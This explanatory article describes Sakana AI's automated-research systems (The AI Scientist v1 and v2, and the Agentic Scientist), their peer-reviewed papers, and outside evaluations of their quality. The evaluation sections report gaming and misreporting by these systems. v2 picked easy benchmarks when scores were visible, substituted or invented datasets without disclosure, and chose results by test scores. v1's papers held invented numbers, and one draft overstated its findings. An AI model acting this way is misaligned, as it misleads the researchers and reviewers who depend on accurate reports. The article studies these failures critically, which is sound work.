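# Sakana AI's AI Scientist and the thesis of fully automated research

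## What is The AI Scientist, and how does it turn a topic into a paper?

The AI Scientist is a family of software systems that use large language models to do machine learning research. Given a topic, a system proposes an idea, writes and runs the experiment code, plots the results, writes a paper in academic conference format and then reviews it. The Tokyo company Sakana AI released the first version (v1) in August 2024 and the second (v2) in April 2025. A successor with a different design, the Agentic Scientist, followed in October 2026.

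Sakana AI built v1 and v2 with Jakob Foerster's laboratory at the University of Oxford and Jeff Clune's group at the University of British Columbia, and built the Agentic Scientist on its own. Automated research is only part of the company's work. On its blog, Sakana AI (2026) advertises products that combine several language models into one service, and in November 2026 it announced a subsidiary for defence and intelligence work.

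### The claim and its two parts

Programs that make discoveries are older than language models. By the 1970s, DENDRAL was working out the structure of chemical compounds and the Automated Mathematician was looking for new mathematical concepts. Later systems predicted the shapes of proteins and proposed new materials. Each did one kind of task, within limits set by its designers. In *The AI Scientist*, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024) said they had gone further with "the first comprehensive framework for fully automatic scientific discovery". The peer-reviewed account of v1 and v2, *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), was published in *Nature* in March 2026 and describes "a pipeline for automating the entire scientific process end to end". The body of the later paper is about as ambitious as the first, but its title is narrower, with "AI research" in place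 of the "Open-Ended Scientific Discovery" in the full 2024 title.

The thesis is that a machine can carry out every stage of research, from the idea to the reviewed manuscript, with nobody doing scientific work in between, and that the results will improve as the underlying models get better. In 2024 Sakana AI listed the flaws of v1 and expected all of them to improve, "likely dramatically". By March 2026 the company was writing of a "clear scaling law", because newer models had produced papers with higher scores. Those scores came from the Automated Reviewer, a language-model reviewer that the same team had built.

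The two parts need separate evidence because either could be true without the other. A pipeline might run unattended for years but produce poor papers, or the papers might steadily improve while one stage, such as choosing a worthwhile question, still needed a person.

In UBC's *Researchers create an “AI Scientist” that conducts its own scientific research* (2026), Clune imagines future communities of AI agents whose discoveries build on one another. (An agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as running code or searching the literature, over many steps.) For now, The AI Scientist works only in computer science. Machine-learning experiments usually take place entirely on a computer, so a program that can write and run code can do all of the work. Chemistry or biology would need robotic laboratories, or people to do the bench work. Working in machine learning also means that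 the system studies the same technology it is made of.

### v1: extending a human's experiment

v1 starts from a template, a small and complete experiment that a person has written and that already runs. In one of the templates of 2024 the code trains a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn random noise into samples resembling its training data. To keep this cheap, the data are just points in a plane that form a circle, a line, two crescents or a dinosaur. The template also includes plotting code and a blank conference paper in LaTeX, the typesetting language of the field. People add one or two seed ideas, such as a change to the learning rate, and the language model takes over from there.

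The AI Scientist first builds an archive of ideas. It gives a language model the ideas already in the archive and prompts it for an interesting new direction, which the model then refines over a few rounds of self-criticism. Each entry has a title, a plan for the experiments and the model's own scores from 1 to 10 for interestingness, novelty and feasibility. The sixth idea in one diffusion run was to split the network into two branches, one for the overall shape of the data and one for fine detail, and to let the network learn how much weight to give each branch at each step. The model scored this idea 9 for interestingness and 8 for both novelty and feasibility. Lu and colleagues used this example to point out that language models tend to overrate their own ideas.

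The model then checks whether each idea is novel. It searches Semantic Scholar, a search engine for academic papers, for up to ten rounds and discards any idea that looks too close to existing work. Here too, the model judges its own ideas. The check was not strict, as 49 of the 51 diffusion ideas passed with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

v1 gives the idea to Aider, an open-source coding assistant, which lists experiments and edits the template to run the first. If the code crashes or exceeds its time limit (two hours per experiment), v1 sends the error message back to Aider, which may try up to four more times. After a successful run, Aider writes notes in the style of a lab journal and revises its plan based on the result before the next experiment. This cycle can run up to five times. In the two-branch example, the new network cut the estimated gap between generated and real points by 12.8 percent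 on the dinosaur.

Aider fills in the blank paper section by section from its notes and plots, under instructions to use only results that the code has produced. Up to twenty more rounds of literature search supply the references and the related work section. Another pass removes repetition, then the LaTeX compiler runs and any errors go back to Aider to fix. v1 cannot see images, so it writes about each figure solely from its notes on what the figure should contain. The two-branch idea became an 11-page manuscript.

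Last, the Automated Reviewer reads the text of the paper. It follows the guidelines the NeurIPS conference gives its human reviewers, listing strengths and weaknesses, giving an overall score from 1 to 10 and recommending acceptance or rejection. In the 2024 version, the language model GPT-4o wrote five separate reviews and then merged them, acting as a senior reviewer. It gave the two-branch paper a 5 and recommended rejection.

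The AI Scientist is then meant to add the finished idea and its review to the archive so that later ideas can build on them, as in a human research community. In the runs they reported, however, Lu and colleagues saved time by having the model generate all its ideas first and then running the experiments in parallel, so no idea could draw on an earlier result. They saw no drop in average review scores from this shortcut, which is somewhat reassuring. But because of it, the 2024 results don't show whether v1 can accumulate knowledge.

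The 2024 paper covered diffusion models, small language models trained on text such as the works of Shakespeare, and "grokking", in which a network abruptly starts to get new examples right long after memorising its training examples. Many ideas did not become complete papers. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the system completed papers for 38 of 51 diffusion ideas, but only 20 of 52 language-modelling ideas.

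The widely repeated cost of about $15 a paper comes from these 2024 runs and is now out of date. A batch of some fifty ideas took about 12 hours on eight Nvidia H100 chips and, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, cost about $250. Nearly all of that went on fees for the language model, because the experiments were so small that computing for them cost very little. The $15 figure also leaves out the human labour that went into the templates.

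### v2: no template, and a tree of experiments

Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) designed v2 to address two weaknesses of v1. Somebody had to write a new template for every new topic, so a process meant to be automatic still relied heavily on human work. Each experiment also built directly on the one before, so v1's research tended to be short-sighted and seldom explored a question in depth.

In v2, a person describes a topic, and the description can be as brief as the theme of a workshop (a smaller meeting attached to a conference, with a lower bar for papers than the main event). The system then generates proposals like grant applications, each with a hypothesis, a summary, planned experiments and risks. It can search the literature while developing an idea, whereas v1 searched only afterwards. Next, it writes its own starting code.

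The experiments pass through four stages:

1. A prototype. The stage ends when a basic version of the experiment runs.
2. Tuning. The system adjusts settings such as the learning rate until training is stable and the code works on at least two datasets.
3. The main agenda. Here the system tests the idea itself until the computing budget for the stage runs out. If the runs finish much faster than planned, it suggests harder experiments.
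4. Ablations. An ablation is an experiment that removes one component of a method to see what that component contributes. This stage also ends with its budget.

Within each stage, v2 does a tree search: it tries several versions of an experiment in parallel, then branches from the most promising. Each version is a node in the tree. To create a node, a language model writes a plan and a script, and the system runs the script. If the script crashes, the system labels the node "buggy" and stores the error message. Otherwise, it plots the results and passes the plots to a vision-language model, which can read images as well as text. If this model finds a problem, such as a missing legend or a misleading axis, the system also labels the node "buggy". A node that passes both checks is labelled "non-buggy".

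The system then expands several nodes of the tree at a time. With a preset probability, it picks a buggy node and tries to repair it. Otherwise, a language model chooses a non-buggy node to improve, based on performance, training progress and plot quality. At the end of each stage, a language model selects the best node, which becomes the root of the next tree. The system also repeats the winning experiment with different random seeds so the paper can report averages and spreads. Yamada and colleagues allowed up to 21 nodes in the first stage and 12 in each of the others, and limited each run to an hour.

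The method came from AIDE, an earlier program for machine-learning engineering that ranks its nodes by a single number such as accuracy. Research can seldom be ranked this way, because a run can score well without answering a research question, and a failed hypothesis can be the most informative result. v2 therefore uses a language model to judge the nodes, so the search can be no better than that model's scientific judgement.

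The Nature paper includes a tree from one run. Its topic was shortcut learning, in which a network relies on an incidental cue, such as the background of a photograph, because the cue is easier to learn than the object itself. The hypothesis was that suppressing whatever the network learns fastest could reduce this reliance. At the root of the tree, v2 made a version of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, in which colour serves as the shortcut. It then tested whether slowing the learning of particular weights made the network more robust.

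Much of what followed was repair work. One node fixed a crash in training, sharpened the shortcut signal and added CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Another balanced the combinations of colour and digit because some had no examples. Another tuned the strength of the suppression. Later, v2 added Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures whose backgrounds are misleading clues to the species. It replaced unbalanced splits of the data with balanced samples and switched to a network already trained on images. The final ablations varied settings such as the length of the warm-up period and the strength of the penalty.

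The work moves sensibly from a toy dataset to two realistic ones, as a graduate student's might, but it had some human help. v2 normally loads its data from Hugging Face, a public repository, and its prompt lists ten example datasets. For anything else, people download the data and add instructions to the prompt. Lu and colleagues name CelebA and Waterbirds as exceptions to the use of Hugging Face, so someone seems to have made both available to the system.

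When the tree is complete, v2 merges the results into a few figures, writes the paper in a single pass, and then revises it in rounds. It uses the vision model again at this stage to check that captions match figures and that no figure appears twice. One paper takes from several hours to about 15 hours.

The two papers on v2 list different models. According to the appendix of the April 2025 paper, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the experiment code and GPT-4o gave the feedback and the summaries, while the main text mentions OpenAI's o1 for revising the manuscript. The Nature paper lists newer models: o3 for ideas and criticism of the code, Claude Sonnet 4 for the code, GPT-4o for images and o4-mini for reviewing. v2 used the older set to produce the manuscripts it submitted to a workshop in 2025, one of which scored high enough for acceptance.

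People supplied the theme for those manuscripts, decided which of the system's ideas to pursue and chose among the finished papers, but they edited no code or text. Yamada and colleagues compare this to a professor deciding which student's work is ready to send out. The comparison is fair, but deciding what is worth pursuing is a large part of a professor's job.

### The Agentic Scientist: contracts, rubrics and an audit

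By 2026 coding agents could write and debug long programs on their own, so keeping an experiment running was less of an obstacle. Lange, Grillotti and colleagues (2026) describe a different problem in *The Agentic Scientist*. Autonomous research agents stay close to their initial ideas and drift into hill-climbing, repeatedly changing a program and keeping whatever raises a fixed score. This often produces a well-tuned program but very little understanding. The new system adds procedures meant to keep the agents focused on a hypothesis.

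The AI Scientist begins with a task specification, which contains a simple starting program, an evaluation program that checks and scores each attempt, and the rules both must follow. It can also include a second evaluation program for the final result. Researchers can write the specification themselves or have agents draft it from a short brief. If agents draft it, one designs the experiment, another reviews the design, a third writes the code, and a judge checks that the code follows the brief. The judge also checks that the search and the final evaluation use separate data, because a program developed on the final evaluation data could score well without working on new data.

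Several workers then investigate in parallel. Each works in research cycles and shares its conclusions with the others after every cycle. Each cycle is split between two agents. The ideation agent reads the task and the history of earlier attempts but may not run anything. It must produce a falsifiable hypothesis, a plan and a choice of rubrics, which are written criteria that the result must meet. The execution agent then works from these, writing, running and revising code within a fixed budget. Because the hypothesis is recorded before the first run, the system cannot change it unnoticed to fit the results.

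An attempt fulfils its contract only if it meets all the rubrics. But a correct program with a higher score becomes the worker's new best, and so the starting point for later cycles, even if it doesn't meet them. Because the search still selects programs by score, the Agentic Scientist is closer to AIDE in this respect than v2 was. The score doesn't depend on a language model's taste, but somebody has to express the research question as a score.

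After the search, the system studies the winning program. Agents propose baselines (simpler methods for comparison) and ablations, each of which must isolate a single change. Other analyses examine how the program behaves, but may not retrain or alter it. After these studies, a writing agent drafts the paper and a map that links each claim to its supporting data. An independent audit agent checks the draft against a read-only copy of the results and flags mismatched numbers and overstated conclusions. The draft goes back for revision until it passes or reaches the limit on rounds. In v1, by contrast, the main protection against invented results was an instruction in the prompt.

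| | v1 (2024) | v2 (2025) | Agentic Scientist (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Working code for one topic | Description of a topic | Research brief or task specification |
| Experiments | Up to five, in sequence | Tree search in four stages | Parallel workers in repeated cycles |
| What picks the best attempt | No search among alternatives | A language model's judgement | A score from an evaluation program |
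| Checks before the review | Error messages; prompt instructions | Vision model criticises plots | Rubrics, baselines, audit of claims |
| What people supply | Template and seed ideas | Topic, some datasets, choice of ideas and papers | Brief and budget; further steering if they wish |

Given a brief, the Agentic Scientist can produce a finished manuscript on its own, or researchers can steer it, check its work and take responsibility for the result. Lange and colleagues call the second option the co-scientist setting. The project's only paper accepted by a conference, ALIFE 2026, was produced in this setting with a development version of the system, and people edited the text.

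## Did its papers pass peer review, and what does that show?

Two papers from this family of systems have passed peer review. One is v2's 2025 workshop paper, which the system's makers withdrew before publication. Researchers produced the other with the Agentic Scientist, and ALIFE 2026, a conference on artificial life, accepted it as a talk.

### The experiment at ICLR 2025

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) is one of the three leading machine learning conferences. One of its 2025 workshops, "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", asked for papers on the limits of deep learning, including sensible ideas that had failed in practice. Sakana AI and its university partners arranged with the organisers to submit three papers written by v2. ICLR's leaders agreed, and the University of British Columbia's ethics board approved the study.

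The workshop reviewed 43 papers, including these three. Its reviewers knew that some submissions might be AI-written, but not which ones, and they could decline to review such papers. One of the three received scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, and its average of 6.33 put it in the top 45 percent. The other two, about mislabelled training data and pest detection, scored too low to be accepted.

The organisers never made a final decision on whether to accept the paper. They and the team had agreed beforehand to withdraw every AI-written paper after review, whatever its scores, because the field had no rules yet for publishing such work. The organisers therefore skipped the meta-review, in which they would normally weigh the reviews and make that decision. Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) acknowledged that the organisers could in theory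 have rejected the paper at that stage. A year later, Lu and colleagues reported the organisers' view that it would "in all likelihood" have been accepted.

That seems right, since the workshop accepted 70 percent of papers, about 30 out of 43, and a paper at the edge of the top 45 percent would rank about nineteenth. But the team has labeled the result less carefully over time. Yamada and colleagues listed it as "Workshop Acceptance-Worthy" in 2025, and Lange and colleagues listed it as "Conference Workshop Acceptance" in 2026.

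### A penalty that didn't help

The paper is about compositional generalisation, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. Someone who can add and multiply can work out a sum they have never seen before, whereas neural networks often fail at this. v2 proposed to help them by adding a penalty to the quantity that the network minimises during training:

total loss = task error + λ × (change in representation from one step to the next)

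Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. The network was an LSTM, an older design that reads a sequence one symbol at a time. v2's hypothesis was that representations that change little between steps would make the network more likely to build its answers from reusable parts.

v2 tested this on artificial arithmetic expressions. The penalty brought no significant improvement and sometimes made learning worse. More complicated expressions were harder for the network with or without it. v2 reported all this as a negative result, which suited the workshop, and the reviewers liked how clearly the paper presented it.

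All the reviewers wanted a better explanation of why the penalty should work. They also wanted tests on other kinds of network and on tasks other than arithmetic. v2's original proposal had included standard benchmarks for compositional generalisation, machine translation and interpreting questions about geography, but the finished paper used only synthetic data.

Two of the three reviewers allowed the team to publish their reviews. One gave the paper a 7 and was fairly confident. The other gave it a 6 with a confidence of 2 out of 5, which on the workshop's form means the reviewer quite likely missed central parts of the paper.

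Even the confident reviewer seems to have misunderstood the method. An LSTM turns each incoming symbol into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and uses it to update a running summary of the sequence, called the hidden state. The code applied the penalty to the embeddings, but Yamada and colleagues warned that the paper's unclear description might lead readers to think the penalty acted on the hidden state. The confident reviewer did think that, praising the idea of "squeezing" the hidden state, and so endorsed an experiment that v2 hadn't run.

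The most serious flaw was that about 57 percent of the test set also appeared in the training set, because v2's code drew both at random from the same generator and never checked for duplicates. This matters because the paper was about generalising to new combinations, and a network can answer a repeated question from memory. The overlap would therefore have diluted any benefit of the penalty on new expressions. The negative result may still be correct, but this experiment is weak evidence for it. The team found the overlap by examining the code, and neither of the published reviews mentions it.

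The paper also had smaller errors. It credited the LSTM to a 2016 textbook instead of to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, who introduced it in 1997. One caption described a graph incorrectly, and the text contradicted a figure in which a different network clearly did better than the LSTM. That network got a perfect score mostly because the task was easy, as the team found when it tried harder versions.

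The team judged the paper a borderline accept for the workshop and thought none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference. I see no reason to dispute either judgment. The team deserves credit for publishing the faults, most of which no outsider had noticed.

### What a pass at this workshop is worth

The main ICLR conference accepted 32 percent of papers that year, less than half the workshop's rate. If each of three submissions had an independent 70 percent chance of acceptance, at least one would get in 97 percent of the time (1 − 0.3³). This is only an illustration, since papers from one system probably share weaknesses, and nobody knew v2's chances in advance. But it shows that getting one paper out of three accepted doesn't take much. In Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready*, the information scientist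 Jodi Schneider said that a mediocre graduate student could do as well. Clune himself called the papers "okay but not great".

The 70 percent acceptance rate, however, applies to papers that people thought worth submitting, and a page of nonsense would have had a much lower chance. v2's paper ended up near the middle of a field of mostly human-written papers, which is new for a program. We can infer very little from this result about how often v2 can do that. With one success in three, a standard 95 percent confidence interval for the underlying success rate runs from about 1 percent to 91 percent.

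Reviewers' decisions are also inconsistent. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites two experiments by NeurIPS, another of the three leading conferences, which sent some of its submissions to two separate committees in 2014 and 2021. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Kirgis and colleagues add that a developer can submit many cheap AI-written papers and report only the successes. That objection is weaker here because the team disclosed both failures and says it submitted to no other venue.

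The selection took place earlier, before any reviewer saw a paper. The size of the pool depends on which account one reads. Yamada and colleagues describe about twenty ideas on core machine learning and roughly twenty on practical applications. The team's later, more detailed count is 25 and 136. From these, people chose three ideas, and v2 made 30 attempts at the experiments and produced 37 drafts:

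| Submitted paper | Ideas in the pool | Attempts at the experiments | Drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for compositional generalisation (passed) | 25, shared with the next row | 8 | 24 |
| Mislabelled training data | 25, shared | 6 | 7 |
| Pest detection | 136 | 16 | 6 |

The people who selected the paper that passed judged it among the best of 24 drafts. Lu and colleagues describe the criteria as fit with the workshop's topic, correct code and correct formatting. According to Sakana AI's announcement, the team sent the three papers it thought were best, considering quality and diversity. That sounds like editorial judgement, while the criteria Lu and colleagues give sound like a routine check. The selectors also asked whether current language models could realistically carry out an idea, which takes some knowledge of the field.

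The team replies that filtering changed only the cost, because without it v2 would have written the same three papers along with many worse ones. This is a good answer to anyone who suspects that people secretly improved the successful paper. It also supports the claim the team set out to test, that v2 could produce at least one paper able to pass review. Yamada and colleagues say plainly that they did not try to measure how often it could.

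But the reply doesn't show that v2 could have found the winning paper by itself. A researcher who writes 24 drafts and can't tell which one is good still needs a colleague who can. At Clune's estimate of around $140 per paper, thirty attempts would cost roughly $4,200, which a company can easily afford. But sending all 37 drafts to the workshop would have nearly doubled its reviewers' work. *The AI Scientist-v2* describes verifying the output of such systems as "time-intensive". For now people do that work, and the price per paper doesn't include it.

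The choice of workshop helped as well. Unlike most venues, it welcomed papers on methods that don't work. Sakana AI defended the choice by arguing, correctly, that science suffers when researchers hide their failures. But a failed experiment needs especially careful checking, because a bug or a flaw in the test, such as the duplicated test data, can produce the same result as a bad idea.

### Who was first?

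In March 2025 Sakana AI announced what it believed to be the first fully AI-generated paper to pass ordinary peer review. Two other companies, Intology and Autoscience, made similar claims about ICLR workshops that spring for their systems, Zochi and Carl. TechCrunch's *Academics accuse AI startups of co-opting peer review for publicity* (2025) reports that only Sakana AI had told the conference's leaders beforehand and obtained the reviewers' consent. Several academics criticised the other two for using unpaid reviewers without their consent.

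Autoscience's system, Carl, may have passed peer review before v2, since Autoscience says that workshops accepted Carl's papers first. But people wrote the related work sections, polished the language and corrected the citations and formatting. The papers also went to a "Tiny Papers" track, which had lower requirements than most workshops. On average the reviewers recommended rejection, but the track aims to be inclusive and accepted them anyway. Much of this account comes from Sakana AI, a competitor, though Sakana cites Autoscience's own technical report and published reviews.

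Zochi has the strongest venue of the three. Later in 2025, Intology reported a Zochi paper in the main proceedings of the Association for Computational Linguistics conference, a leading venue for language technology that is much harder to publish in than a workshop. People helped with that paper too. Kirgis and colleagues say people were involved in preparing the manuscript, reviewing it internally and responding to reviewers, and Scientific American adds that people verified the results before submission. For Zochi's earlier workshop papers, the team behind v2 says that people steered the experiments and made the figures by hand.

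Sakana AI's claim to be first therefore depends on the words "fully AI-generated". It has the best case of the three for that description, because nobody edited the code or text of its paper. The claim fails without that qualifier, because venues accepted papers from both rivals, while v2's paper never got a final decision.

### The paper at ALIFE 2026

The Agentic Scientist's paper went to a main conference, and people did much more of the work. *Diffusing Blame* (Yamada, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026) studies a way of training neural networks that is closer to biology than the usual method, backpropagation. Backpropagation passes the error at the output back through the layers using the same connection strengths that carried the signal forward, and biologists have found little support for this in brains. Error Diffusion, a rule from 2000, instead sends the error directly to every layer.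 It also fits Dale's principle, under which each neuron either excites or inhibits all the neurons it connects to.

The original rule could only choose between two classes. The Agentic Scientist extended it by giving each hidden unit the error of one output, chosen by the remainder when the unit's number is divided by the number of classes. With ten classes numbered 0 to 9, for example, unit 23 gets the error for class 3. The Agentic Scientist also found three adjustments that made training more stable. The resulting networks classified 96.7 percent of handwritten digits correctly, but only 61.7 percent of the small photographs in the CIFAR-10 dataset. A rival rule that ignores Dale's principle reached 69.1 percent on the photographs. The paper describes its CIFAR-10 result as "still far from competitive" with standard training. In simulated control tasks, the method did better than backpropagation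 on one, about as well on another and worse on two.

Human researchers chose the research direction, the baseline and the benchmarks, and wrote the first rubrics. One rubric banned disguised backpropagation, which an agent might well have tried in order to raise its score. They also moved the best program from image classification to the control tasks. Before submission, they checked the code against the hypotheses, the tables against the code and every reference against its source. They removed citations that didn't support the text and added missing ones, including the original work on Error Diffusion, which is now available only on an archived web page.

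These edits added text equal to 17.5 percent of the system's draft and deleted 10.7 percent of it. Lange and colleagues call them "limited" in one place and "thorough" in another. The percentages don't show which description is right, because a small edit can change a finding. The draft said that the new method "significantly exceeds" backpropagation in cases where the two performed about equally. The researchers added statistical tests and changed this to "on par". Without this change, the paper would have made a false claim in its main comparison.

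The three reviewers recommended a strong accept, a weak reject and a weak accept. The reviewer who recommended a weak reject found the link to neuroscience interesting but thought the paper might belong at a neural network venue, and asked for clearer notation. The team submitted only this paper, so it had one chance of success instead of the three it had at ICLR.

After acceptance, the researchers revised the paper even more heavily, inserting 32.8 percent and deleting 15.6 percent. They mostly clarified the text but also added control results for networks that obey Dale's principle, which the reviewers had not seen. The published paper still gives inconsistent average scores for its method on Craftax, an exploration game, with 20.9 in one passage and 23.0 in another. The higher figure seems to belong to a variant that doesn't follow Dale's principle.

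The paper lists six people as authors, and they take responsibility for it. In the acknowledgement, they say they used AI to generate ideas, run experiments autonomously and refine hypotheses. That is a large share of the research, and the paper's acceptance is good evidence that the system is useful to experts who already know what to ask and check. The acceptance can't show how the reviewers would have judged the unedited draft.

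## How good and how new is the research it produces?

Peer reviewers have judged only four papers from these systems, and people selected or edited all four, so the systems' ordinary output, including failures, is a better guide to the quality of their research. Sakana AI released the code of v1 and v2, so outside researchers have been able to run both versions and check the experiments behind the papers.

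### An outside test of v1

In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) used v1 with GPT-4o to research energy-efficient recommender systems, the programs that suggest films or products. They wrote a template with a simple recommendation algorithm and a standard set of film ratings. They also supplied two seed ideas, and v1 added ten more.

Five of the twelve experiments failed because v1 couldn't repair its own code. In the other seven, it changed little of the template. The first round of edits lengthened the template by 8 percent on average, and each later round by less than 2 percent.

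Some experiments ran but gave wrong answers. One concerned cross-validation, a way to estimate how well a model will do on new data. A researcher splits the data into parts, trains on all but one, tests on the part left out, and repeats this until each part has been left out once. One of the seed ideas, e-fold cross-validation, saves energy by using fewer parts when fewer are enough. v1 planned to try two to five parts, but its code used two every time, and it never re-ran the ordinary method for comparison. The results made e-fold look better than the full method, which Beel and colleagues say is impossible by design. In another paper, v1 called an algorithm energy-efficient because training took 115 seconds instead of 116, although it used more memory.

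The seven finished manuscripts were no better. The median paper had five references, and only five of the 34 references across all seven dated from 2020 or later. Four papers contained wrong or invented numbers, and four had structural faults such as missing figures or a leftover placeholder reading "Conclusions Here". Beel and colleagues compared the work to that of an unmotivated undergraduate rushing to meet a deadline.

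The evaluators were also impressed by the low cost and the time saved. Model fees came to $6 a paper, and they thought Sakana AI's figure of $15 was realistic for larger experiments. Each paper took about 3.5 hours of human work, mostly on the template, whereas they estimated that an undergraduate would need 20 to 40 hours. But the 3.5-hour figure includes papers with wrong numbers, and counting only the three papers without them raises it to about eight hours each.

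The test was small, with one template, one dataset and one topic, and it evaluated an old system running on a 2024 model. v2 addressed several of the faults with tree search, repeated runs and checks on figures. But in 2026 Lu and colleagues still admitted similar ones: naive or underdeveloped ideas, code that doesn't implement the main idea correctly, a lack of rigour, duplicated figures and inaccurate citations. Better debugging can't fix most of these, because code can run without errors and still test the wrong thing.

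### Old ideas under new names

v1 labelled all twelve ideas in this test as novel, including both seed ideas, which Beel and colleagues knew were not. Another was micro-batching, in which a program processes its training examples in small groups. This is a well-known technique.

The novelty check fails in this way because it depends on a keyword search. The language model describes an idea in its own words, searches for those words and reads the abstracts that come back. If an earlier author used different words, the relevant paper may not appear, and v1 treats the lack of a match as evidence that the idea is new. Sometimes the search fails even when the terms are the same. v1's paper on e-fold cross-validation cited none of the existing papers on the method, although they use that exact term and Semantic Scholar lists them.

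In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) studied how often such overlaps occur. They asked 13 experts to look for the sources of 50 research documents written by language models. Ten of the documents were papers written by v1 that its makers had published as examples. Four were proposals from an earlier study of AI-generated ideas, and Gupta and Pruthi generated the other 36 with that study's code and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

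The experts scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (a method that matches one or two earlier papers point by point). A 4 meant that much of the method came from two or three earlier works without credit. Gupta and Pruthi counted both 4 and 5 as plagiarism and asked the source papers' authors to confirm each case. The authors confirmed 12 of the 50 documents, or 24 percent. The total rises to 36 percent if it includes cases in which the authors could not be reached. Three of the ten v1 papers were among the confirmed cases, two with a score of 5 and one with a 4.

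One of the two that scored 5, "DualDiff", combines two diffusion models and learns how much weight to give each. The experts traced it to an earlier paper called "Switch Diffusion Transformer". Both divide the work with the same mechanism, and DualDiff's "diversity loss" closely resembles the earlier paper's "diffusion prior loss". v1's twenty rounds of citation search had not found "Switch Diffusion Transformer". In a proposal from the earlier study, a "weighted adjacency matrix" was renamed a "resonance graph".

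Gupta and Pruthi told the experts to assume plagiarism and try to prove it, and they discuss the confirmation bias this invites. The source authors lowered four scores by two points or more, so the confirmation step removed some doubtful cases. A bigger problem is that no expert examined human papers with the same suspicion. People also rework old methods, and without that comparison it is unclear whether v1 borrows more than an ordinary author does. "Plagiarism" is also a strong word for what could be either recall or reinvention. The earlier authors deserve credit in both cases, but reinventing a good method would show some ability.

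The study is much stronger evidence against the automatic novelty check. Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise 480 published papers as new proposals. When shown a disguised proposal next to its source, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o each recognised the match 89 percent of the time. When they had to find the source through Semantic Scholar, Claude succeeded 51 percent of the time and GPT-4o 69 percent. The plagiarism service Turnitin caught none of the 36 disguised proposals that Gupta and Pruthi gave it.

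v2 came out after this study. It searches the literature while it develops an idea, which should help, but perhaps not very much. The program that wrote the 36 new proposals also retrieved related papers before suggesting anything, and the source authors still confirmed seven of its proposals as plagiarised.

New ideas may also be less valuable than they look. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) cites a large study in which people judged ideas from language models more novel than those of human experts. The advantage disappeared when researchers carried out the ideas in a follow-up study.

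### Errors that don't appear in the paper

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested whether v2 and Agent Laboratory, another open-source system, run the experiments their papers describe, as readers would normally assume. The researchers invented a task that could not have been in either system's training data. Each example is a row of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule, such as "exactly three triangles", determines whether the right answer is "accept" or "reject". Because they controlled the data, they could set a separate trap for each of four kinds of error.

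The first was choosing convenient benchmarks. v2 had to pick four of 20 datasets without knowing how difficult each was. When the prompt gave no earlier results, v2 spread its choices evenly across the five difficulty levels. When the prompt listed the best existing score for each dataset, 47 percent of v2's choices came from the easiest level. Agent Laboratory mostly took the first four datasets on the list.

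The second was leakage of test data into training. Luo and colleagues secretly flipped 20 or 30 percent of the test labels, so even a program that had learned the rule perfectly would score only about 80 or 70 percent. Four of v2's 20 runs reported between 97 and 100 percent. In these runs, v2 had used only part of the data provided or made up a new dataset, rather than training on the test data, and the paper sometimes didn't disclose the change. According to Undark (2026), the final reports seem to have attributed some of these results to the original dataset.

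The third was reporting only the more flattering of two equally valid measures. Luo and colleagues found no sign of this, but in about 40 percent of runs v2 did not follow its instructions and replaced both of the measures they had defined with others.

The fourth was selecting results after seeing the test scores, and here v2 did worst. Researchers are supposed to choose among versions of a program by their results on training and validation data, and to use the test data only once, at the end. Otherwise they may pick a version that got lucky on the test. Luo and colleagues gave v2's selection step five versions of an experiment, ranked from best to worst on every measure. It chose the best in 82 percent of trials and never chose the worst. When they reversed only the test scores, v2 chose the version with the worst training and validation results in 49 percent of trials, compared with 10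 percent for Agent Laboratory.

This fault is in the step that guides v2's whole tree search, so it could inflate results on any topic where test scores are visible. To catch this, a judge in the Agentic Scientist checks that the search and the final evaluation use separate data.

Luo and colleagues then tested how well an outside reviewer could detect these errors. For each type of error, they assembled 200 projects, half of them flawed, and had a language model judge which were flawed. They had inserted some of the flaws themselves. With only the finished paper, the model was right 51 percent of the time, about as good as guessing. With the logs and code as well, it was right 74 percent of the time. The gain was largest for data leakage, where accuracy rose from 46 to 80 percent. With the logs and code, the model still missed about a fifth of the flawed projects and wrongly flagged 30 percent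 of the sound ones.

Other evidence supports this. *CodeScientist* (Jansen, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) reports 19 claimed discoveries from a different system. After outside reviews, code inspection and replication attempts, six still counted as minimally sound and at least incrementally new. In Fujimura's 2026 system, a model from another company re-runs each study from its records before the paper is revised, and it found problems of interpretation in all five first drafts. Better models have not removed the need for such checks. EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers*, from December 2026, describes an assessment of 135 papers produced by nine research agents. Only 21 were free of integrity defects, and none met all the criteria set by scientists.

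### How far to trust the Automated Reviewer

Much of Sakana AI's evidence on quality, including the rise in scores with newer models, comes from its Automated Reviewer, which now runs on OpenAI's o4-mini. Lu and colleagues tested the reviewer on human-written papers that ICLR had accepted or rejected. Some of the older papers and decisions may have been in o4-mini's training data, so the results for 2025 papers are the fairer test.

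Their main measure is balanced accuracy, the average of two rates: the share of accepted papers that the reviewer also accepts, and the share of rejected papers that it also rejects. Guessing gives 0.5. On the 2025 papers the Automated Reviewer scored 0.66, the same as human reviewers. But it accepts 52 percent of the papers it should reject and rejects 17 percent of those it should accept, while the corresponding figures for humans are 17 and 52 percent.

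Suppose that 100 papers arrive and 32 deserve acceptance, in line with the main conference's acceptance rate in 2025. These error rates would then give:

| | Automated Reviewer | Human reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Good papers accepted | 27 | 15 |
| Bad papers accepted | 35 | 12 |
| Good papers rejected | 5 | 17 |
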